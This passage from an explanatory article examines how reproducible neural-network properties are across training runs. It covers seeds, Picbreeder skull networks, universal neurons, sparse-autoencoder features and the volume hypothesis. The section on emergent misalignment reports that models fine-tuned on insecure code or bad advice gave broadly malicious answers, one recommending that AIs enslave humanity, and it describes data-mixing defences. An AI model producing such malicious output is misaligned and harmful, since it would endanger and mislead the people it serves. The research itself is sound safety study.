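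Something similar can happen within a single run. Training is path dependent if early chance events affect the final network. To test for this, she could save several runs at an early point and continue each of them many times with new orders of the data. Suppose half of all complete runs develop the quotation neuron. If continuations of the same saved run nearly always agree, but different saved runs give different results, then something before the saving point determined whether the neuron would develop. If the continuations of each run split evenly, the outcome was still undetermined at that point.

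The answer may differ between properties of the same network. In the experiments on untrained transformers, the random initial weights produced a preference for particular tokens that was still detectable after training. Yet changing the seed usually leaves the loss about the same.

### Runs that developers discard

Mingard and colleagues discard any run that fails to reach perfect training accuracy within a set number of steps. This is sensible for their purpose, but it means that they measure frequencies only among successful runs. If 450 of 1,000 runs produce f and 100 fail, f's frequency is 45% among all runs and 50% among those they keep.

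Developers may also discard a run that trains well if the model does badly on their tests. The 97% in the table is based on the assumption that 80% of models with the quotation neuron pass those tests, but only 20% of models without it do. The developer then keeps 74% of all runs, made up of 72% with the neuron and 2% without it, so the neuron is present in 72/74, or about 97%, of the kept models.

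Selection matters far more for rare properties. If a property appears in one run in 20 and always makes a model the best of its batch, a developer who releases the best of every 20 runs will release a model with that property 64% of the time. A researcher who reruns the recipe ten times would have a 60% chance of never seeing it. She might conclude that the released model was a fluke, although the developer's selection made the property likely.

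### Two networks that draw the same skull

Ordinary training may be unable to produce some low-loss networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found possible examples on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates. Users picked the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site mutated the networks behind them to make the next 15. Mutations could change weights or add neurons and connections. Users didn't have to aim for a particular picture, but one lineage of networks eventually produced a picture of a skull.

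Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing its computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull. Each of the 100,000 training steps used all the pixels, so only the initial weights were random. The trained network's picture looks identical to the original.

Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so one can draw it as a picture too. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the layers are a patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing one weight in the bred network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network "fractured",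 because it draws the two sides of the face by separate computations, and "entangled", because features that should be independent affect one another. They call the bred one unified and factored. Images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

The formula for P_OPT(f|S) treats the two skull networks as the same outcome, because they draw the same picture. The bred network is also in the Rashomon set, since its own picture is the target and its loss is zero. So a network that draws this skull doesn't have to be fractured, even though gradient descent produced a fractured one.

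It is less clear how rarely gradient descent would find a unified network. Kumar and colleagues show six trained networks, two for each of three pictures, one with the original mix of activation functions and one with ReLU. If we treat these as independent draws, the true rate of unified networks could still be as high as 39%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The three bred networks aren't a random sample either, because they come from thousands of pictures that people had liked enough to publish, though an earlier systematic study found that well-organised networks were common on the site.

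One objection is that the trained network may be orderly if we look at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Kumar and colleagues checked this by analysing the main directions of variation in each layer and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained skull still looked fractured, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. They chose which weight changes to print, but they published the full set.

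A more serious problem is that Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in several ways at once. People chose the pictures, the networks grew as they evolved, and there was no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that gave the same evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target explains part of the difference between Picbreeder's networks and trained ones. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) kept the open-ended breeding but replaced the people with AI models that judge images. Its skull network was less fractured than the trained one, but it didn't separate features such as the eyes and mouth as neatly as the human-bred network did. Human taste may therefore account for some of the neatness of Picbreeder's networks.

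Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters most. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures built on it. This would be path dependence, which one could test by using gradient descent to train a network on the ancestors' pictures in order, ending with the skull. If that network were unified, the cause would be the order rather than the breeding.

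It's also uncertain how far findings from a network that learns one picture apply to language models, which learn from far more varied data. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have a single procedure for adding or just more separate ones, and we can't determine which from its answers alone.

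### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In a second case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. In one answer quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model responded to a request for three philosophical thoughts by recommending that AIs enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it and got the same effect by training on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health and car maintenance.

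According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, Betley and colleagues found the effect by chance and were surprised by it. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising the results were. A survey like this shows whose expectations a claim of surprise refers to, but not what else the fine-tuning could have produced.

One alternative is a model that gives bad advice in one field and behaves normally everywhere else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues built such a narrow model by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the broadly misaligned solution took a smaller change to the weights and was more stable than the narrow one. After a little more training without the penalty, the narrow model's misalignment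 spread.

Kaczér and colleagues built their own narrow models from a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model. Their best method adds ordinary helpful examples to the harmful data, increasing its size by 5%. They choose examples with good answers that misaligned models are much less likely to give than the original model is. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful data. "Broad" is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" is the percentage for questions in the field of the training data.

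| Harmful data | Broad, ordinary | Broad, mixed | Narrow, ordinary | Narrow, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 52.80 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 21.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 18.23 |

The added examples removed 94% of the broad misalignment on average and left the narrow kind almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same in all four fields. A drift penalty was less selective. With the medical data, it cut the broad rate to 1.58% but also cut the narrow rate to 35.77%, so that model had learned the bad advice less well.

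Narrow models therefore exist, and a small change to the data is enough to reach them, but the original data might never lead to one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for one without changing the data. They fine-tuned a larger Qwen2.5 on risky financial advice, using learning rates that declined smoothly, restarted or went up and down in cycles. They searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions. The biggest difference between such runs shrank as they enlarged the evaluation, as it would if it were noise. Broad misalignment seems typical of this model and data under these schedules, though other settings might give a different result.

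Results are mixed for wider classes of models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates of misaligned answers for models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice (26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%). Changing the starting model made much more difference in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which covers 12 open models. Emergent misalignment appeared with both seeds in two of them and with only one seed in three others. The rates also depend on the judge, the threshold and the questions, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

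Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment shouldn't surprise anyone who looks at the original model. They measured the distance between that model's activations on each general question and its activations on the harmful training prompts. Questions closer to the training prompts tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. Putting the same training content in another format, such as writing advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

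The correlation is good evidence that misalignment spreads in a pattern. But it only predicts which questions will get the worst answers. Someone who knew all the distances beforehand might still not have expected any malicious answers.

### Let the rival explanations choose the class

A researcher who calls a property surprising usually wants to rule out some other explanation of it. She should compare her model with the models that would exist if that explanation were true. This means holding fixed whatever the competing explanations share and varying whatever differs between them.

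Suppose she thinks that her quotation neuron came from the dialogue in her training text. If the rival explanation is a lucky run, she should try other seeds. If the rival is that this architecture develops such a neuron whatever text it is trained on, more seeds won't help, because the neuron would keep appearing under either explanation. She has to train the same architecture on text without dialogue. If the neuron appears in 90% of runs with dialogue but only 10% without, finding it in a model trained on dialogue favours her explanation by nine to one.

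Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether the search method affects a network's internals. They were right to hold the picture and the layout fixed, but they would need many more seeds to claim that gradient descent almost never finds a unified network.

One rival explanation for emergent misalignment is that any fine-tuning damages a model's good behaviour, whatever the examples contain. The right comparison is with the same checkpoint fine-tuned on good answers to similar questions. Kaczér and colleagues found no misaligned answers to general questions after fine-tuning on good medical advice, compared with 19.75% after bad advice. The rate was 1.34% after secure code, a third of the 4.01% after insecure code, so some of the damage from code may not come from the security holes. Neither result explains why the misalignment was broad, which would require a comparison with models that learned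 the same bad advice without becoming misaligned on other topics.

If the rival explanation is that a company picked an unusual training run, the alternatives have to include the runs it discarded, and outsiders rarely know how many there were.

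## How often do properties recur when training is repeated?

Unlike most companies, researchers who train smaller networks can publish every run, including the failures. But their studies often include only a few runs, which limits what they can show about how often a property occurs.

### What n runs can show

Kumar and colleagues found no unified network among the six they trained, which still allowed a true rate of up to 39%. The same calculation works for any number of independent runs, n. If none of them has a property, setting (1 − f)ⁿ to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on its frequency f:

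f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

By the same reasoning, a property that appears in all n runs has a frequency of at least 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs | If no run has the property, its frequency is at most | If every run has it, its frequency is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 25 | 11% | 89% |
| 50 | 6% | 94% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

Showing that a property is very rare or very common takes many training runs. To show with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, a researcher needs 299 runs without it. To show with the same confidence that it occurs in at least 95% of runs, she needs 59 runs that all have it. If she chose the property after seeing it in one network, she should leave that network out of the count.

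### Similar scores, different answers

Early studies of this kind mostly repeated fine-tuning. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of BERT on the same data. The copies scored about the same on ordinary test examples but generalised very differently to examples unlike those in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues later called the general problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score don't determine which of many networks training will produce. In 2022, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT models pretrained from different seeds, so that researchers could study repeated pretraining as well.

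van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that generate text. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and had ten runs at each size. Each run had its own initial weights and its own shuffling of the training documents, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

At each size, the runs reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often chose different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two tests of school science, κ between runs was about 0.5 at the end of training. For models that pick each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of questions. Repeating the training therefore reliably reproduces a model's accuracy, but often not its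 correct answer to a particular question.

Two of the 50 runs failed: their loss spiked during training, and they finished with clearly lower accuracy than the others. Both were among the ten largest models, which is weak evidence that larger models are less stable. If all 50 runs had been equally likely to fail, two failures would have fallen in the same size group 18% of the time.

Averages can also hide differences in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training on artificial symbol sequences before training on text. In models with 3 billion weights, the average benchmark score rose by 1.7 to 1.9 points across three seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher with a single seed could have reported that the method harmed grammar or that it helped,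 depending on the seed.

### Outcomes with two peaks

A standard deviation describes the spread well if most runs are near the average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that for some abilities they aren't. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the networks formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

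This bears on a dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size, although a single series of runs could show a jump. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing failure at the smaller sizes and success at the larger ones, and might conclude that the ability requires a minimum size. Such a minimum is also possible, because in one exception to the gradual rise, networks with two layers never learned to add the longer numbers well, while some with three layers did.

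Sceptics have argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure based on the loss and still found the two clusters.

Training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive, so researchers in one study took a finished Qwen2.5 model with 500 million weights, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training it. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mix of news articles and multiple-choice questions. When 5% of the data were questions, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The distribution of training loss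 across the copies had a single smooth peak, so a developer who monitored only that loss would not have noticed the split.

The clearest example is a grammar task, again with 80 seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules, one based on sentence structure, as in English, and the other on word order. The two rules give different answers on the test sentences, so a network scores 100% if it learned the English rule and 0% if it learned the other. With six layers, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the average score describes none of them. A small sample can also miss the less common result. If one run in five learns the word-order rule, a sample of three runs will miss it 51% of the time.

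It is unclear how often ordinary pretraining produces two-peaked outcomes like these. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks where they expected a split, and in the Qwen experiment every copy kept most of the same pretrained weights. The fifty Pythia runs include only ten at each model size, too few to answer the question, since ten runs have a 35% chance of missing a cluster that contains 10% of outcomes.

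### Neurons, attention heads and circuits

Comparing the insides of two networks is harder than comparing their scores. Neuron 512 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 512 in another, so researchers need a rule for pairing up components.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran five copies of GPT2-medium, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated with it most strongly, and averaged these four correlations. They then subtracted the average they got after randomly rotating the other copies' activations, and called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

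Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160m but 4.2% in the smaller GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled reason to set the threshold at 0.5. The neurons that passed seem to be more than chance matches, because they usually had clear interpretations, and a neuron with a close counterpart in one copy tended to have one in all four.

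Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are larger units than neurons. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 versions of small GPT-like models. They trained each version with up to eight layers 50 times and each twelve-layer version five times. They compared each head with the best-matching head in the same layer of every other network and scored the similarity of their attention patterns, with 1 meaning identical. In one eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the middle layers were generally the least stable.

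These scores depend on choices that have little to do with the model's abilities. Longer test prompts lowered them. Changing the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, raised them substantially in the deeper models while leaving performance almost unchanged. Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, is more stable than the heads. However, they measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another, so its scores are not on the same scale as those for heads. CKA can also be very insensitive to differences between networks. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), CKA maps of which layers resemble each other correlated at about 0.995 across three seeds.

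The count also depends on how specifically the property is described. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar points in training in every seed of a small Pythia model. But the layer can change between seeds. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers rarely check a circuit in another seed, cites Rivière and Trott's finding that this happened with the heads most responsible for distinguishing the senses of an ambiguous word. "A linear probe reads location from layer 6" might therefore fail to recur in a new network only because the information is in layer 5 instead.

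He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits causally in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They ran a network on two inputs and copied the activity of a few components from one run into the other. If the output changed to match the copied activity, those components carried the relevant information. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of components for which copying their activity had this effect in more than a chosen share of trials.

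In the first experiment, 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, learned to report whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. With a threshold of 90%, the circuit had two components in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. If the true frequency of four-component circuits is 1 in 30, a study with ten runs would have a 71% chance of finding none.

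He and colleagues then tested five models that had the smallest GPT-2's architecture and differed only in seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a coat to", where the answer is "Anna". At a threshold of 90%, all five needed two attention heads, so "two heads are enough" looks like a property that always recurs (though five out of five only puts its frequency above 55%). At 95%, some needed two heads and others three, so whether the property recurred in all five models depended on the threshold.

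### Features that depend on the tool

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add a second source of randomness because they are also trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. For Pythia-160m, two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per autoencoder, the figure was 30%. Unshared latents were usually harder to interpret, but many had good descriptions, so a clear description doesn't show that a latent would recur.

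Repeating training many times shows how often each latent recurs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. A latent from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others on average, but the rate varied widely. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing latents from the first group damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing latents from the second, even four times as many.

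As a group, the unstable latents covered nearly the same subspace, or set of directions, in every run, so they weren't simply noise. Each autoencoder divided that subspace up differently, just as two people can describe the same tabletop with differently angled grids, neither more correct. To test this idea, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation could work, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2. If it does, the use of a subspace may be a property of the network even when the individual features an autoencoder finds there are not.

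All these results come from retraining the autoencoder on one network, so they don't measure how the network itself varies between seeds. If a researcher compares two networks by training one autoencoder on each, some mismatches will come from differences between the networks and some from variation in autoencoder training. She should first compare two autoencoders trained on the same network. If those share only 42% of their latents, finding that autoencoders trained on different networks share 40% would be little evidence that the networks differ.

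### How the matching rule changes the count

The published percentages for autoencoders rest on different definitions of a match. Each latent has a direction that it adds to the reconstruction and another that determines when it is active. The usual test is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sets out three measures:

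- the average similarity between each latent and its closest counterpart;
- the share of latents with a counterpart above 0.7;
- the share that have the same partner by both directions, with both similarities above 0.7.

The last is the rule that Paulo and Belrose used, and it can never give a higher count than the second. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that latents add to the reconstruction, which is one reason their numbers look better. Another is that they used smaller autoencoders. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matches across seeds fell from 91.8% for a dictionary of 512 features to 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, although the largest also used twice as many features at a time.

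Allowing two latents to share a partner makes little difference in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matched set when they required one-to-one pairs, and so did Paulo and Belrose. The threshold has more influence, since raising it lowers the share of latents counted as stable for every type of autoencoder tested.

Features that match in direction may still affect the network differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature found by one autoencoder from an image-processing network, separately removed its matched partner found by another autoencoder, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Across three settings with five autoencoders each, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs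 passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners.

At the layer where the researcher removes the features, the corresponding error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely the features' activity agrees across the image, and r is the strength of the second feature relative to the first. For given values of c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². If two features have c = 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, the error is at least 0.51 even when they are active in exactly the same places. That is twice the permitted 0.25, which would require c to be at least 0.87. Li found that this layer error predicted the result at the output correctly for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting. Many pairs that count as the same feature under a 0.7 rule would therefore have noticeably different effects if someone removed them.

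### When there is only one run

Developers usually train a frontier model only once because another run would cost too much. Van der Wal and colleagues list several sets of repeated runs. The set with the largest models contains ten 7-billion-weight models with the Llama 2 architecture, and its intermediate checkpoints are not public.

One training run is enough to support a claim about the model it produced. A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release contains some mechanism doesn't need to consider the other models it might have trained. But if the claim is about the training recipe, and the recipe's only run produced a model with the property, we can say with 95% confidence only that more than 5% of runs would produce it. A Bayesian who began by treating every frequency as equally likely would now give the property a two-in-three chance of appearing in a second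 run, but the prior alone already gave it a one-in-two chance of appearing in any run.

Researchers can train small models many times and extrapolate to larger ones. In the Pythia runs, curves showing how well probes could extract linguistic information during training correlated at 0.94 or more between model sizes. Part of that correlation is expected, because the amount of information rises during training at every size. Extrapolation can also fail when runs split into distinct groups only in larger models. In the grammar experiment, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single peak around 70%, from which a researcher could not have predicted that six-layer networks would divide into those scoring 100% and those scoring 0%. Extrapolation is more reliable if the property's frequency has stayed steady over several model sizes.

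Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute than repeating pretraining, and it can be done on the frontier model itself. It shows how often a property recurs across fine-tuning runs, but the resulting models all share one pretraining run, so they count as only one sample of pretraining.

Comparing checkpoints from a single run takes almost no extra compute if the developer saved them. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of universal neurons stay universal at later checkpoints, but circuits can be less stable. In one of the language models that He and colleagues studied, the circuit, measured at the 95% threshold, grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares ten checkpoints of a model with a billion weights and finds that a measure of how far a task's examples rely on the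 same components fell from 44–67% early in training to much lower values later. A property may therefore depend on when training happened to stop. But even a property present at all ten checkpoints has appeared in only one run, so the lower bound on its recurrence rate remains 5%, rather than the 74% that ten separate runs would give.

Finally, researchers can compare models from different developers. These are separate runs, but the developers draw on much of the same public text, use similar architectures and read the same papers. By a rule of thumb from survey statistics, n observations with an average correlation of ρ provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 would count as about 1.7 independent ones. If none of the five had the property, the upper bound on its frequency would be roughly 83%, instead of the 45% for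 five independent runs. Nobody has measured ρ for frontier models, and it probably differs between properties. If all five models represent places in the same way, the cause might be the text they share, and if one doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether the reason is its data, its architecture or its seed.

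## Does training favour the functions that fill more of parameter space?

Anyone who has a trained model's weights can study the region of parameter space around them. If training finds each kind of network roughly in proportion to the space it occupies, researchers could use the size of that space to judge how likely training was to produce that kind of model, even if the developer trained it only once. Several groups have tested this idea, mostly on small image classifiers.

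### Many settings, one function

Two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, we can rearrange the neurons, along with their connections, in about 10^2,640 ways without changing what the network computes. If the neurons use ReLU, we can also double all the weights going into one of them and halve those coming out. The parameter-function map, as Mingard and colleagues call it, takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes.

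Some functions are computed by far more parameter settings than others. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0, and four always output 1. The other 11 each compute a different function. The neuron computes AND, for example, only if w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1.

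Suppose the training data require an output of 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0). Four functions fit, and a total of 15 settings compute them. Twelve of those settings always output 0, so someone who draws settings at random until one fits will get the always-0 function 80% of the time. Drawing one of the four functions at random would give it 25% of the time.

In symbols, P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f (here 12/27), and P(S) is the probability that they fit the training set S (15/27). The probability of f among random networks that fit S is

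P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every f that fits S. The B stands for Bayesian, because this is the posterior we get by treating the initialisation distribution as a prior and ruling out every network that makes a training error.

In larger networks, too, some functions fill much more of parameter space than others. Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that the probability of a function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as its shortest description gets longer (recounted in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). In 2024, Teney and colleagues found that in untrained networks, an overwhelming share of parameter space computes functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. Deep ReLU networks that give almost the same output for every input are an extreme case.

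A preference for simple functions would help random sampling to generalise, or get new examples right. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a bound on the number of training examples needed. The bound depends on −log p, where p is the probability that a random network matches the function that produced the labels. If p falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, −log p only doubles.

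### Two forms of the volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis extends this from random networks to trained ones. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions. The strong version is that training draws networks from the Bayesian posterior, with density proportional to

ρ(θ) e^(−L(θ))

where θ is a setting of the weights, ρ is the initialisation density and L is the training loss. Two settings with the same loss and the same initialisation density would then be equally likely results of training. Scherlis and Belrose think that this is probably false for real networks.

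Their basin version is weaker because it compares whole low-loss regions and makes no claim about where in a region training will stop. If one region has three times the initialisation probability of another, training should end in it three times as often. In both versions, the optimiser only has to find low loss without adding a bias of its own, and the architecture is responsible for good generalisation because it gives simple functions more of parameter space.

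### Training against random sampling

Mingard and colleagues compared P_B(f|S) with P_OPT(f|S), the probability that training produces f. Here f is again the list of labels a network gives the test set. In their main experiment, they trained a two-hidden-layer network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, yet a few tens of labellings made up 90% of the results of training. The same few tens made up 90% of the results of random sampling, and the two probabilities for a given labelling were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average error rates were also close, at 1.88% for training and 1.61% for random sampling.

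Mingard and colleagues could only approximate the random networks in this comparison. If every label were a coin toss, finding a random network that fits 10,000 images would take about 2^10,000 tries. They therefore sampled from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is exact only for random networks with infinitely wide layers. They kept their networks' layers wide to stay close to this limit, but critics doubt that the result applies to practical networks.

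The agreement may also be less impressive than the huge number of labellings suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so they could estimate the probability of a set of errors by multiplying the error rates for single images. If training and random sampling merely tend to misclassify the same digits, their probabilities for hundreds of labellings will match. Such a match isn't guaranteed, though. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of an infinitely wide network in infinitely small steps, never produced labellings that made up about a third of the results of actual training.

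Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, sampled real networks instead. They drew weights at random until a network labelled every training image correctly, a method they call guess and check. With very few training images, these networks did about as well on test images as those trained by gradient descent. They also showed that worse solutions existed by changing the loss in a toy problem so that gradient descent fitted 11 training examples but failed on five test examples.

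Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the near-tie to the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from −1 to 1, an unusually wide range. A network with large weights gives extreme outputs, so its loss is tiny as soon as it gets every training label right, and gradient descent then nearly stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large weights, gradient descent reached 83.6% on test images and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard initial weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

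The change of scale doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which label a ReLU network of this kind predicts. Among networks with no training errors, each labelling has the same share of the initialisation distribution at either scale. Yet changing the scale changed the results of training by almost 13 percentage points. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already made no training errors, but gradient descent improved nearly all of them. At least with this little data, gradient descent does more than remove training errors, and the networks it favours occupy a small part of the space.

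Peleg and Hein's results on network size are more mixed. Wider networks did better after gradient descent, but width barely improved guess and check. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and gradient descent got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, which fits the volume hypothesis, and the benefit of width to the optimiser.

### What happens with more data

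Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. If each label were a coin toss, 16 images would take about 65,000 guesses on average, and 32 images, the most that Peleg and Hein used, would take about four billion.

Pakman and colleagues reached 600 images in ten classes by restricting each weight to −1 or +1, which lets them measure volume by counting networks. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks. g(A, Q) is the number of these that classify A training images correctly and have test accuracy Q. They estimated g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy.

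The algorithm starts with g = 1 for every pair (A, Q) and walks through the networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a step from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

and after each step it multiplies the estimate for its current pair by a fixed factor. Pairs that many networks share soon have high estimates, which makes the walk less likely to enter them and pushes it towards rare networks that guessing would never find. Once it has visited all the pairs about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and starts a finer round. The longest run took 645 hours.

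Among the networks with no training errors, g peaks sharply at one test accuracy, and random sampling would almost always give that accuracy. The table compares it with the accuracy of gradient descent, adapted to binary weights, for the base model. The last column divides the error rate of random sampling by that of gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Images | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
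|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. They tested three architectures on both sets of images, with full-batch and mini-batch gradient descent, which makes 12 comparisons. The advantage shrank in all 12 from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600 images it shrank in eight and grew in four, and at 600 it was still between 5.4 and 13.5 points.

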